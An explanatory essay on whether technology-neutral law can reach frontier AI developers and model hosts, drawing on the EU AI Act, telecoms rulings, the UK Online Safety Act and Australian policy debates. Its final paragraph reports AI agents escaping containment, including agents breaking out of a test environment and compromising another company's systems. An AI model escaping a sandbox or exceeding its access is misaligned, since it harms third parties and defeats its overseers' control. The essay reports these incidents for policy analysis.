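# Can technology-neutral regulation reach frontier AI developers and the companies that host their models?

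## Who builds, hosts and uses frontier models, and what it means for a law to reach them

Technology-neutral regulation sets rules for a function, conduct or result without naming the technology used. Under negligence law, for example, a person who fails to take reasonable care must pay for the harm that follows, whether they were using a ladder or a computer. Laws on consumer protection, privacy, computer crime and online safety are also mostly technology-neutral. Many governments say these laws already apply to artificial intelligence (AI).

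How far technology-neutral regulation reaches depends on the company, and several companies are usually involved in a single AI product. The hard cases are frontier developers and hosts. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Hosts rent out the computing power that models run on, or distribute models to others. Amazon, Microsoft and Google do both.

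### A hospital and its suppliers

Suppose a hospital's emergency department buys a triage assistant from a software vendor. A nurse enters notes on an arriving patient, and the assistant suggests how urgent the case is. The vendor has not trained a language model of its own. It pays to use a frontier developer's model, which a cloud platform runs in its data centres.

The example is invented, but it is close to real research. In January 2026, *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* tested a language model combined with triage guidelines and similar past cases. On real notes from one centre, the system matched an expert consensus about as well as expert nurses did. The researchers proposed using it as a second reader that flags doubtful ratings for senior staff. Because they tested it on old notes, the result does not establish how such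 a tool would perform with live patients.

The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. It knows the patients, sees what happens to them afterwards and decides whether a nurse may overrule the assistant. It can change its own procedures or drop the product, but it cannot change the model and has little means of finding out why one chest pain got a higher rating than another. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI by name, defines a deployer as a party using an AI system "under its authority". *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applied that wording to real incidents, and its coding rules assign the role according to how a system is used, not the type of company involved. Under those rules, an organisation that runs a system on other people, such as an employer or a public body, is the deployer, but an AI company that leaks what its users typed counts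 as the deployer of that processing.

The vendor decides what the assistant is for. It writes the standing instructions that go to the model with each request, connects the model to the triage guidelines, designs the nurse's screen and can swap one developer's model for another's. It is also best placed to test the assistant on triage cases before selling it. Under the AI Act the vendor would normally be the system's "provider", because it developed the system and put it on the market under its own name. If it alters the model itself, it becomes a downstream modifier as well. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) calls a company in the vendor's role a "downstream developer", a term that also covers anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise changes another company's model.

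The frontier developer knows how it trained the model, what tests it ran and where the model tends to fail. It can change the model for future customers or stop selling it, but it may not know that a particular hospital uses it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with older AI systems built for a single task, where developer and customer often worked together and could both foresee the likely harms. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list in advance all the ways its customers will use it.

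The cloud platform runs the model and bills for its use. How much else it knows and controls varies greatly between kinds of host, depending on a few technical facts.

### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and software that uses them to turn input text into output text. During training, the developer has the model predict hidden words (usually the next word) in an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights after each error. This procedure does not specify a final use, such as triage. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations training takes, and some laws use it to identify the most capable models.

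Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a finished model using a much smaller set of examples, say ten thousand past triage notes. Wang and colleagues point out that the vendor can do this without knowing how the developer built the original. It can also happen without the developer's knowledge. Afterwards it is hard to tell whose work produced a given answer, so regulators have turned to a numerical threshold. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) describes European Commission guidelines under which, as a rule of thumb, a modifier becomes the legal provider of the changed model once its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. A vendor tuning a frontier model on triage notes would use far less than that.

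Running a model, or inference, means giving it an input and collecting the output. A vendor can do this in two ways. Its software can send the nurse's notes over a network through an application programming interface (API) and receive an answer, while the weights stay with the company that runs the model. Whoever controls the interface can set terms, watch for misuse and refuse service. Alternatively, the vendor can use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer cannot recall those copies or see what people do with them.

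A hospital may want to run a language model on its own premises to keep patient data private. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Workflow Efficiency via Speech Recognition and RAG* (Sun, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a triage system of this kind, designed at Fu Jen Catholic University in Taiwan. No outside company runs the model, so none could notice a series of bad triage ratings.

### Three kinds of host

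A compute provider rents out raw computing power. It supplies chips, electricity, cooling and network connections, and the customer decides what to run. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, so developers often rent them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a provider could probably tell, from billing records and basic hardware data it already has, whether a large customer is training a model or running one, and how much computation the job used. Without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot tell what text went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, but it can cut the customer off. The paper is a proposal, and Heim and colleagues concede that the methods for classifying jobs still need to work better against customers who try to disguise what they are running. In the hospital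 example, the compute provider may have rented the developer the machines used to train the model a year earlier, and may know nothing about the model's use in triage.

A curated catalogue sells access to ready-made models, usually along with the computing power to run them. The main examples are Amazon Bedrock, Google's Model Garden and the catalogue on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Heim and colleagues leave these services out of their definition of a compute provider.

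On Bedrock, a developer delivers its model to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and AWS copies it into accounts that the developer cannot enter. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer therefore has no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and the model's replies. If the triage vendor buys the model this way, the company that trained it may hold no record of the advice the hospital got, though AWS might. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers are responsible for their inputs and the model's outputs, but AWS may automatically scan traffic for breaches of its own terms or the developer's, and may suspend a customer's access to any model.

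These arrangements are contractual and can change quickly. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted Anthropic's two newest models on Bedrock had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days' storage and human review. With every earlier model on Bedrock, that material had stayed inside AWS. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* set out the same requirement, but AWS had dropped it by November. Under the current version, AWS keeps the content for up to 30 days for Claude Fable 5 and its successors, AWS staff may review it, and Anthropic receives none of it. Some customers can arrange for nobody to keep it. An investigator looking for a record of the triage advice would therefore have had to ask Anthropic in June and AWS in November.

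Microsoft divides its catalogue of over 1,900 models into two groups. It evaluates the first group itself, and hosts and sells those models under its own terms. The second group, which is the great majority, comes from partners and the wider community, who typically check the models themselves. Microsoft filters hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content by default for language models that it serves through an API, but customers can turn the filters off. Microsoft does not run every model it lists. Anthropic operates the Claude models in the catalogue, on infrastructure that Anthropic manages.

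Google Cloud's *Model Garden on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* offers Google's own models alongside open and third-party ones. Customers can use a managed service or deploy open, partner and custom models inside their own cloud project, where Google Cloud promises them full control over the deployment environment. One catalogue can therefore include both a managed model service and self-deployment, which is close to renting raw computing power.

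An open repository stores model files for others to download. Meyers and colleagues give the example of Hugging Face, which offers even more models than the cloud catalogues but without their computing infrastructure. Amazon and Microsoft, which both host models, were among the organisations that gave support or input to their project. A repository can remove a file, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Microsoft's catalogue also includes hundreds of models from Hugging Face, which customers run on Azure, so a model can pass through two hosts before it reaches a user such as a hospital.

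### One company in several roles

Companies rarely keep to one of these roles. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted relationships between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They describe OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot, and note that cloud companies also train models and distribute applications. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, whose models it sells on Bedrock. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, appears in the data as a user of OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. The researchers used a language model to extract the relationships, and private deals are missing, but the individual links seem reliable. Of the 50 they checked by hand, 45 were right in every field and four had sources they could no longer check.

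A law that sorts companies by type will therefore tend to leave gaps. If a statute puts a duty on compute providers and defines them as firms that rent machines to customers, the duty doesn't apply to a company that trains a model in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues avoided this gap by counting internal use as provision, so that a large technology company would be covered even when it supplies compute only to itself.

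### What it means for a law to reach a company

A rule reaches a company if it covers the company, something the company does triggers it, the rule applies in time, and an authority can enforce it.

- Coverage: is this company within the definition? A law that licenses taxi drivers does not bind the manufacturer of the taxi.
- Trigger: has the conduct or harm occurred? A ban on selling alcohol to children does not touch a shopkeeper who has sold none.
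- Timing: does the duty act before harm? A kitchen inspection can close a restaurant before anyone falls ill, while a claim for food poisoning needs a sick customer.
- Enforcement: can an authority compel this company? A city can put a parking fine on a car with foreign plates and never see the money.

The distinction between laws that act before harm and laws that act after it is partly a matter of degree, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. But unlike a lawsuit, a permit requirement or a compulsory test can be enforced by an authority even if no one has been harmed.

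Suppose the triage assistant rates a heart attack as minor and the patient comes to harm in the waiting room. The hospital has a duty to take reasonable care, and a local court can order it to pay if its staff fell short. That duty may or may not extend to a developer that had never heard of the hospital. Even if it does, the claim can be brought only after the injury. If the developer has no office or assets in the country, the patient may win the case but be unable to collect any money.

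### The question in dispute

Every company in the chain can argue that another is responsible. Meyers and colleagues recount that, while EU legislators were considering the AI Act, sellers of AI systems argued that they could not be responsible for risks inside somebody else's model. Model developers replied that they could not be responsible for risks that become real only once somebody builds the model into a product. Both had a point. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) holds that no single entity controls the whole chain, and that putting the whole burden on one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. Wang and colleagues accept the difficulty but still hold developers responsible, because there are only a few of them and they keep control over the systems they release.

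The State of California is suing OpenAI, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats the case as a test of whether existing laws, written for human conduct, can deal with breaches by a company's models and agents after they happen. The wider dispute is whether technology-neutral laws can meet all four conditions for frontier developers and hosts, or whether legislatures have to write rules specifically for those companies. It also concerns how much of the duty should stay with organisations like the hospital.

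## What "technology-neutral" means

Lawyers use "technology-neutral" in at least three senses, which Meyers and colleagues separate.

- Equal treatment: the law should treat technologies that do the same job in the same way. If a bank must check a customer's identity before opening an account, the duty is the same at the counter and in an app.
- Durability: a legislature has no time to rewrite a statute every six months, so it should choose wording that will still work when the technology changes.
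- Not steering innovation: officials should not pick technical winners. Companies should be free to try different designs, and customers to choose among them.

All three usually lead to the same drafting advice, but a rule can meet two of them and fail the third. A strict limit on exhaust fumes from any car treats every engine alike and could stay in force for decades, yet it pushes manufacturers towards electric motors. A government that says its existing laws already govern AI is relying on durability, because it expects words written for older technology to fit the new one. A frontier developer that objects to rules aimed only at companies like itself is appealing to equal treatment, or to the freedom to innovate.

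Meyers and colleagues accept that a legislature may depart from neutrality and single out a technology or business model for an objective reason, for instance because it is a reasonable proxy for risk, or because companies would find ways around a more general rule. They also note that general wording can be harder on small firms, which have to work out for themselves what it requires.

### Origins in telecoms law

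The idea has a long history in European telecoms law. In 2002, as telephone, broadcasting and computer networks were converging, the EU adopted a Framework Directive to put all transmission networks under one set of rules. The directive defined an electronic communications network by its function of carrying signals by electromagnetic means, whatever information they contain. According to Meyers and colleagues, that definition has since covered many new technologies. The directive also required member states to take "the utmost account of the desirability of making regulations technologically neutral". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) quoted that duty in *Skype v IBPT* (2019), a dispute over internet calls. The EU has also applied the principle in data protection and cybersecurity law.

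Scholars soon began to question the phrase. In a 2006 book on "policy one-liners", Bert-Jaap Koops asked whether rules on information technology should be neutral at all. Ilse van der Haar asked in 2007 what neutrality entails, and Meyers and colleagues draw on her paper for their three senses of neutrality. Brad Greenberg's *Rethinking technology neutrality* followed in 2015. The hope behind neutral drafting is that a law not tied to one technology can adapt as technology changes, as Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues explain in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), citing Koops and Greenberg.

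### Four ideas that people confuse with neutrality

A neutral rule can be vague or precise, strict or lenient.

Principles-based rules set a broad standard and leave companies and regulators to work out the details. Such rules are not always technology-neutral. The AI Act's requirement that high-risk AI systems be appropriately accurate is a principle, but it applies only to AI. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is neutral because it binds every vehicle, though it sets an exact number instead of a principle.

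Outcome-based rules set a result and leave the method open. The Belgian telecoms law at issue in the Skype case was technology-neutral but prescribed a method. Anyone offering an electronic communications service, over any kind of network, first had to notify the regulator by registered post. A cap on emissions from diesel engines names a technology but lets manufacturers decide how to meet it. Such a cap is also a precise number, so a rule can be outcome-based without being a principle.

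A rule can regulate the use of a technology without being technology-neutral. The AI Act prohibits some AI systems for social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits, but clerks with paper files could produce the same scores without breaching the prohibition. Negligence law is technology-neutral and is not tied to any particular use.

A country without an AI law doesn't necessarily have technology-neutral laws. Its telephone law, for example, might cover only copper lines. The EU has an AI Act, but it also has a largely neutral data protection law. So whether a government has passed an AI law is weak evidence of how neutral its other laws are, and even weaker evidence of whether they cover a model developer.

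### Laws that assume a fixed chain of companies

A law that names no technology can still depend on one, because the technology affects which companies are involved. Meyers and colleagues give the example of office software, which a customer can install on its own computer or use over the internet from a supplier's data centre. The software's function is the same either way, but a different company controls the running program. They call for "value-chain neutrality", meaning that the law should not favour one arrangement of companies over another without a good reason.

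A rule might require whoever sells a product to test it before sale and correct any faults that appear later. This suits kettles, because the manufacturer can redesign them. But the vendor of the hospital's triage assistant cannot correct the underlying model. The frontier developer can, but it does not sell the assistant. If the hospital builds its own assistant from an open-weight model, nobody has sold it an assistant.

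Meyers and colleagues find this problem in the AI Act, which divides companies mainly into model providers, system providers and deployers. Model catalogues fit none of these categories well. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using other software, are also hard to classify. An agent might arrange travel and then screen job applicants, moving in and out of the Act's high-risk category. Much of the risk arises with the organisation using the agent, because it sets the agent's goals and permissions, but the Act places most duties on the provider.

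They limit their proposal to cases where the choice of technology, and not just commercial strategy, shapes the chain. They also accept that a law may make one company mainly responsible before a product goes on sale, which saves several companies from repeating the same checks. Without these two limits, almost any company could claim that a duty addressed to it breaches neutrality.

### Internet calls and webmail

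Neutral laws rely heavily on functional definitions, which describe what a thing does rather than how it works. For example, the Framework Directive defined an electronic communications service as one that is normally paid for and consists "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals" on electronic communications networks. Companies offering such services had duties that other internet companies did not.

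Skype's software let people call each other over the internet for free, and a paid feature, SkypeOut, let them call ordinary telephone numbers. In 2011 the Belgian telecoms regulator asked Skype to register SkypeOut. Skype replied that it was not active in Belgium and transmitted no signals itself, since other operators carried the calls. The regulator fined Skype €223,454 in 2016. Skype went to court in Brussels, and the court referred the question of definition to the CJEU.

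The CJEU ruled in June 2019 that SkypeOut was an electronic communications service. Skype charged its customers, made the agreements with telephone operators that allowed calls to go through, and was responsible to its customers for the result, so it did not matter who owned the equipment. Skype could not avoid the classification by disclaiming responsibility in its terms of service, because any provider could then exempt itself from the law.

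In this judgment, the court held that the Skype service in dispute was an electronic communications service, although Meyers and colleagues cite it for the view that internet calling services such as Skype fell outside the definition. The court remarked in passing that other parts of Skype's software, such as screen sharing and instant messaging, were not electronic communications services. On one reading, that remark includes free calls between two devices.

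The same court's ruling on Gmail eight days later is a better example of the definition falling short. LexGO's *Gmail* quotes the court's conclusion that a web-based email service which does not itself provide internet access does not consist wholly or mainly in conveying signals. According to Bird & Bird's *The Gmail judgment of the Court of Justice*, the court accepted that Google was involved in conveying signals, but this was not enough, and the German regulator lost. The definition was based on the technical work of moving signals, so it separated services that users could treat as substitutes, such as email and text messaging.

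By then the EU had already written a replacement. A 2018 directive, which came 16 years after the original definition, added a category of "interpersonal communications services". McKenna, a competition lawyer at Matheson, expected both Skype and Gmail to fall within it.

The CJEU's reasoning on SkypeOut could matter for AI, although it concerns only telecoms law. A vendor whose triage assistant runs on another company's model might argue, much as Skype did, that the other company does the real work. Under the CJEU's approach, that argument would fail and the vendor would be responsible. But this would not help a patient hold companies further up the supply chain responsible. The court found that the operators carrying Skype's calls were not responsible to Skype's users, because the operators had no contract with them. A frontier developer often has no contract with a hospital that buys from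 a vendor.

### Chatbots under the UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 was also meant to last. In *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee records evidence from Sir Jeremy Wright, the responsible minister when the government set out its original plans. Wright recalled choosing broad duties of care over a list of dos and don'ts because a list would be out of date almost as soon as it was written.

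The duties are broad but apply only to certain services. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), an explainer from the UK's online safety regulator, describes three kinds: services on which users share content with each other, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search more than one website or database, and it cannot generate pornographic content.

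Weeks later, this gap limited what Ofcom could investigate about Grok, xAI's chatbot, which was available both as an account on the social network X and as a separate service. After reports that people were using the account on X to create and share sexual images of real people, including children, Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. In February, Ofcom (2026) announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. It was still considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography.

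The Act's duties on illegal content apply to material that users share with each other or come across through search, so they do not cover a chatbot's reply in a private conversation. Parliament described the services by their functions, and producing new content for one person was not one of them. Adding web search to a chatbot can therefore bring it under the Act, even if this does not change the risk that it will encourage someone to harm themselves. A better-funded regulator would have had the same problem, because the Act did not cover these replies.

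Parliament responded with the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* explains that ministers can now amend the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation, without a new Act of Parliament. On 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to use the power. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport acknowledged in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) that two chatbots posing a similar risk can be subject to different protections. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers covered by the new rules would have to assess how likely their service is to produce illegal content and reduce that likelihood. Ofcom could fine those that failed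 to do so £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government intends to put regulations before Parliament later that year, so the gap will have lasted more than a year after Ofcom described it. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reported that ministers propose a new category of "AI services", and that the minister in charge wants the rules to be "future proof". The government is thus proposing to repair a law built on general functions by adding a category that names the technology.

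### The AI Act's "AI system"

The AI Act singles out AI for regulation, but it is neutral between kinds of AI because it defines the technology by function. Under the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after it goes into use, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The definition applies whether a system infers by logical rules, from labelled examples or by trial and error. Its wording closely follows a definition agreed at the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

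Someone has to decide what such a broad definition covers. The European Commission has issued guidelines on this. Meyers and colleagues consider them less neutral than the Act itself, though the Commission can revise them more easily than legislators can amend a statute.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still debating the Act. The definition of an AI system covered ChatGPT, but the Act's duties depended largely on a system's intended purpose. That approach suits software for running machinery or assisting judges. The model behind ChatGPT, however, had no single purpose, and other companies could build it into their own products, so much of what would trigger the duties was missing.

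Meyers and colleagues point out that legislators could have kept the original scheme and held whoever built the final system responsible for it. Legislators instead added separate rules for general-purpose models, partly because they thought some risks came from the models themselves, however they were later used. They defined these models mainly by their capabilities, then added a presumption based on a numerical threshold for training compute to identify the riskiest.

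### Does wording or enforcement make a law last?

Ojanen and colleagues concluded that careful drafting may matter less than what happens afterwards. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds designed to bring out disagreements among experts. In 2024 they invited 203 specialists in European AI policy, and 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, including 12 who answered both. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and other non-profits. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and one answered the second.

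In the second round, 18 respondents rated six measures from 1 to 5 on how important they were for keeping the AI Act future-proof.

| Measure | Total score (out of 90) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Enough resources for enforcement | 80 | 4.4 |
| Updating the Act through detailed rules made under it | 71 | 3.9 |
| A technology-neutral definition of AI systems | 65 | 3.6 |
| A risk-based approach | 65 | 3.6 |
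| Developing standards with industry | 64 | 3.6 |
| Supervised test environments ("sandboxes") | 61 | 3.4 |

Twelve of the 18 respondents gave enforcement resources the top mark, while six gave it to a neutral definition. One respondent suggested that a neutral definition of AI might be a "red herring". Another thought that courts could keep the law up to date by interpreting it in light of its purpose. Several criticised weak enforcement of the EU's data protection law, which suggests that neutral wording does not guarantee enforcement.

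The sample is small, and the results are opinions collected before the AI Act came into force. The researchers also departed from usual practice by letting new people join in the second round and not showing participants the full first-round results. They conclude that lasting regulation depends more on enforcement than on a law's scope or technical detail, but none of the six measures concerned which companies the law should cover. The Grok case suggests that scope can matter more, because Ofcom was willing to investigate but the Online Safety Act did not allow it to.

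Respondents agreed less on the related question of whether the EU should proactively regulate the chips and computing power behind AI, and not only its uses. Of the 19 second-round respondents, 58% thought it should, while 21% disagreed.

Ojanen and colleagues find support in the legal scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo's work on the history of European telecoms law. He argued in 2022 that such laws last when legislators stay committed to them, and that the EU's commitment to applying its telecoms rules flexibly had weakened over time.

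Evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee about the Online Safety Act suggests something similar. Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the relevant duties took effect. Wright, who said he felt like a parent of the Act, told the committee that it allowed Ofcom to do more than the regulator was prepared to do. Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that examined the draft law, thought the Act required platforms to look for illegal content proactively, and complained that Ofcom did not read it that way.

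Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped to develop the duty-of-care approach, observed that Ofcom had concentrated on takedown systems and age checks, which the Act specifically mentions. She had expected it to go further without explicit instructions. If her account is right, a law's wording is hard to separate from its enforcement, because a regulator may hesitate to use a broad power against a new technology until a legislature tells it to.

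## The arguments for and against relying on neutral rules

People who want governments to rely on technology-neutral law usually argue along these lines:

1. Law should target harms, not the methods that cause them.
2. General law already binds whoever causes harm, developers included.
3. Where existing law has gaps, legislatures can clarify or amend it.
4. Laws written for AI age fast and burden useful work.

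Supporters of neutral rules conclude that a government should write AI-specific law only when no other law would work. Most of this argument appears in the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). The commission, which advises Australia's federal government on economic policy, recommended that AI-specific regulation be a "last resort", used only where existing law cannot adapt and no neutral rule would work. It meant this test for laws like the EU's AI Act and for mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, a plan the Australian government had just dropped.

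### Targeting harms

The Productivity Commission argues that a law against reckless use of AI in hiring would miss employers who discriminate without AI. It says such a law would also discourage other employers from using AI, even where AI was not the main source of the problem. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, likewise wants law to focus on the bad actor or the harm. Australia took this approach in 2024, when it criminalised sharing sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake.

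Liability works less well when the harm is too large for the developer to compensate. Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion, and releasing its model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose no more than $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million. If a safeguard that removed the danger cost $50 million, the threat of lawsuits would not give the developer enough financial reason to pay for it.

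Defenders of neutral law can answer that a rule about harm can apply before harm occurs, as food hygiene inspections show. The Productivity Commission writes of the "risk of harm", but it concedes that neutral rules are sometimes not enough. Australia requires imported vehicle models to meet detailed design rules before anyone can drive them on its roads, because the government judged that neutral rules would not deal adequately with design defects. The case for relying on neutral rules therefore depends heavily on whether a frontier model is more like a car or more like hiring software.

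The commission also objected that the guardrails regulated processes, such as testing and risk planning, which do not directly prevent harm. This is a fair criticism of paperwork, but for harms that must not happen even once, processes are most of what an inspector can check in advance.

### Whether general law binds developers

The Cato Institute quotes Rohit Chopra, then head of the US consumer finance regulator, as saying in 2023, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." It adds that FINRA, which oversees American brokerages, has referred its members to its existing rules, and that courts have punished lawyers for filing documents with citations invented by AI. The Australian Government's *AI and Australian law* lists general laws that may apply to organisations that fail to secure their AI systems, including directors' duty to act with care.

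These examples all concern organisations and professionals that use AI. They show that a deployer cannot escape its duties by blaming the software, which few people dispute, but they leave open whether the company that trained the model owes anything to the brokerage's customer or the lawyer's client.

The Productivity Commission accepts that it may be unclear whether the developer, the deployer or the user should be held responsible for a harm, and that a model's opacity can make the cause harder to prove. Australia's Treasury found that the definition of "manufacturer" in consumer law may need amending to clarify what each business in the AI supply chain must do. In its chapter on copyright, the commission also points out that Australian law requires developers to get permission before they copy protected works for training, but most training happens overseas, where that law does not apply.

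AI agents create a different problem. *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government by Good Ancestors, a charity that campaigns for an AI law, points out that many computer crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. If a user gives an agent a lawful task and the agent breaks into a database to complete it, the user and the developer may both have lacked criminal intent.

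A law may also cover a harm that no regulator is responsible for monitoring. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) concedes that existing regulators have most AI risks under control. Australia's medicines regulator is best placed to deal with AI in medical devices, and its aviation regulator with AI in aviation. But the article argues that no one is responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI. A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign policy think tank, calls reliance on older legislation a "structural gamble" because some risks cut across privacy, competition, employment and national security.

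Negligence and consumer law apply in every sector, including those without their own regulator, and anyone with a good claim can go to court. The Productivity Commission also wants regulators to work closely with Australia's new AI Safety Institute so that the government's approach is consistent. This addresses the complaint about coordination better than the complaint about responsibility, because agencies can coordinate well and still each regard a model's general capabilities as another agency's job.

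### Finding and closing the gaps

The Productivity Commission proposes a sequence of steps called gap analysis. The regulator that knows a field first asks how people use AI there, whether that use makes serious harm more likely than it would be without AI, and which parties can influence the outcome. It then considers whether existing law would be enough with better guidance or enforcement. If not, the government amends the law, and writes a new one only if amendment fails. Any new law should be technology-neutral if possible.

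The commission's model is a 2025 review in which the medicines regulator found its legislation "largely appropriate" for AI but said some definitions might need work. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, welcomed this kind of approach because the uses of AI are so diverse and complex.

A review that starts from particular uses can examine a triage assistant, but it may miss a frontier model's ability to help someone carry out a cyberattack, because that ability is not confined to any sector. The Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research organisation, told the commission that this method suits ordinary technologies, including some AI, but not the most advanced general-purpose systems. Those systems have no single purpose, their capabilities develop unpredictably, and scientists poorly understand how they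 work. The institute proposed a national scientific body to measure what these systems can do and to support more adaptable rules, but did not ask for an immediate AI law.

Regulators may also lack the information to find a gap. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 people working in national security and found that the US government cannot verify what frontier developers claim about their products, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Respondents blamed underinvestment in testing and the absence of independent evaluation. They also worried that the industry could gain influence over a government that depends on its expertise.

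Australia plans to build regulators' expertise through its AI Safety Institute, which will test new technology and share what it learns with them. *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) reports that the institute was still recruiting staff in March 2026. Neither a neutral law nor an AI-specific one would itself give officials this expertise, but an AI-specific law could require developers to hand over test results. A neutral law would need an equivalent power to be as useful.

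Timing is also disputed. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney wanted the government to run a quick gap analysis alongside its work on the guardrails. The Productivity Commission replied that officials would then be designing the guardrails without knowing where the gaps were. Finishing the analysis first is sensible if gaps close quickly, but in the UK, the gap in online safety law that Ofcom described in 2025 will remain open until at least 2027.

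### Cost, ageing and vagueness

The Productivity Commission argues that new AI rules would overlap with existing ones, and that companies would face uncertainty until courts had tested the new rules. An industry association told the Commission that the long debate over Australian AI rules had produced a "wait-and-see" effect among investors. Amazon, which hosts other companies' models, was among the businesses that generally favoured delaying mandatory rules until the gap analyses were complete. Trade unions and child-safety groups were among those that disagreed, and many said AI was moving too fast to wait.

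The commission's main statistical evidence on cost comes from studies of the EU's data protection law. One found that technology venture investment in Europe fell by 24% relative to the United States after the law took effect, and another found that the number of apps entering the market halved. The commission notes that most of this research covers the short term and that companies may have adapted since.

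A bigger difficulty for the argument is that the EU's data protection law is largely technology-neutral, so the studies are evidence that strict regulation is costly whether or not it names a technology. The Cato Institute warns that privacy and child-safety laws could hold AI back, and that agencies could stretch their existing rules too far. It suggests "sandboxes", in which a regulator lifts certain requirements for a limited time, as a possible step towards permanent deregulation.

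The AI Act supports the argument that technology-specific rules become outdated, since legislators had to rework its structure after ChatGPT appeared. But neutral rules can become outdated too, as when the EU had to replace its neutral definition of a telecoms service.

Critics of neutral rules reply that a standard such as "reasonable care" doesn't specify which tests a developer should run, or when a model is safe enough to release. Montu, a healthcare company, told the commission that unclear guidelines and liability were making organisations hesitate to adopt AI. MYOB, which sells accounting software, wanted to know who in the supply chain would be legally responsible.

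AI-specific rules can be just as vague, though. In CEDA's *AI regulation in Australia*, the Actuaries Institute objects that the ten proposed guardrails lacked the detail a practitioner would need to apply them confidently. Brennan, Gibbons and colleagues, in a joint report by the e61 Institute and the Human Technology Institute, suggest that preferring neutral rules gives businesses more lasting certainty than either a permissive approach or a prescriptive one focused on AI. The uncertainty may therefore depend less on whether a rule names AI than on whether anyone has worked out the details.

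### The case for rules aimed at frontier developers

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. The gravest risks come from what a model can do, before anyone puts it to a particular use.
2. Some of the resulting harms would be too large or too permanent to deal with afterwards.
3. The developer can reduce these risks more effectively than anyone further down the chain.
4. Existing law does not make developers do so before release, and voluntary promises are not enough.

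The conclusion is that legislatures should write duties for frontier developers that apply before a model's release. (Some supporters would attach the duties to the company as a whole instead of to each model.)

*Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and influential paper published in July 2023 by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, described three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to stop people misusing a model once it is in use, and the capabilities can spread quickly through open release, theft or imitation. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and powers to enforce compliance, possibly including licences. Under the standards, a developer would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, base the release decision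 on the results and keep monitoring the model afterwards. Several of the co-authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

Much of this argument was a forecast in 2023, but by August 2026 its supporters could point to actual incidents. LawAI (2026), the newsletter of the Institute for Law & AI, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks. In one of them, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. Mackenzie Arnold, who runs the institute's US work, told the newsletter's readers that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use their models internally.

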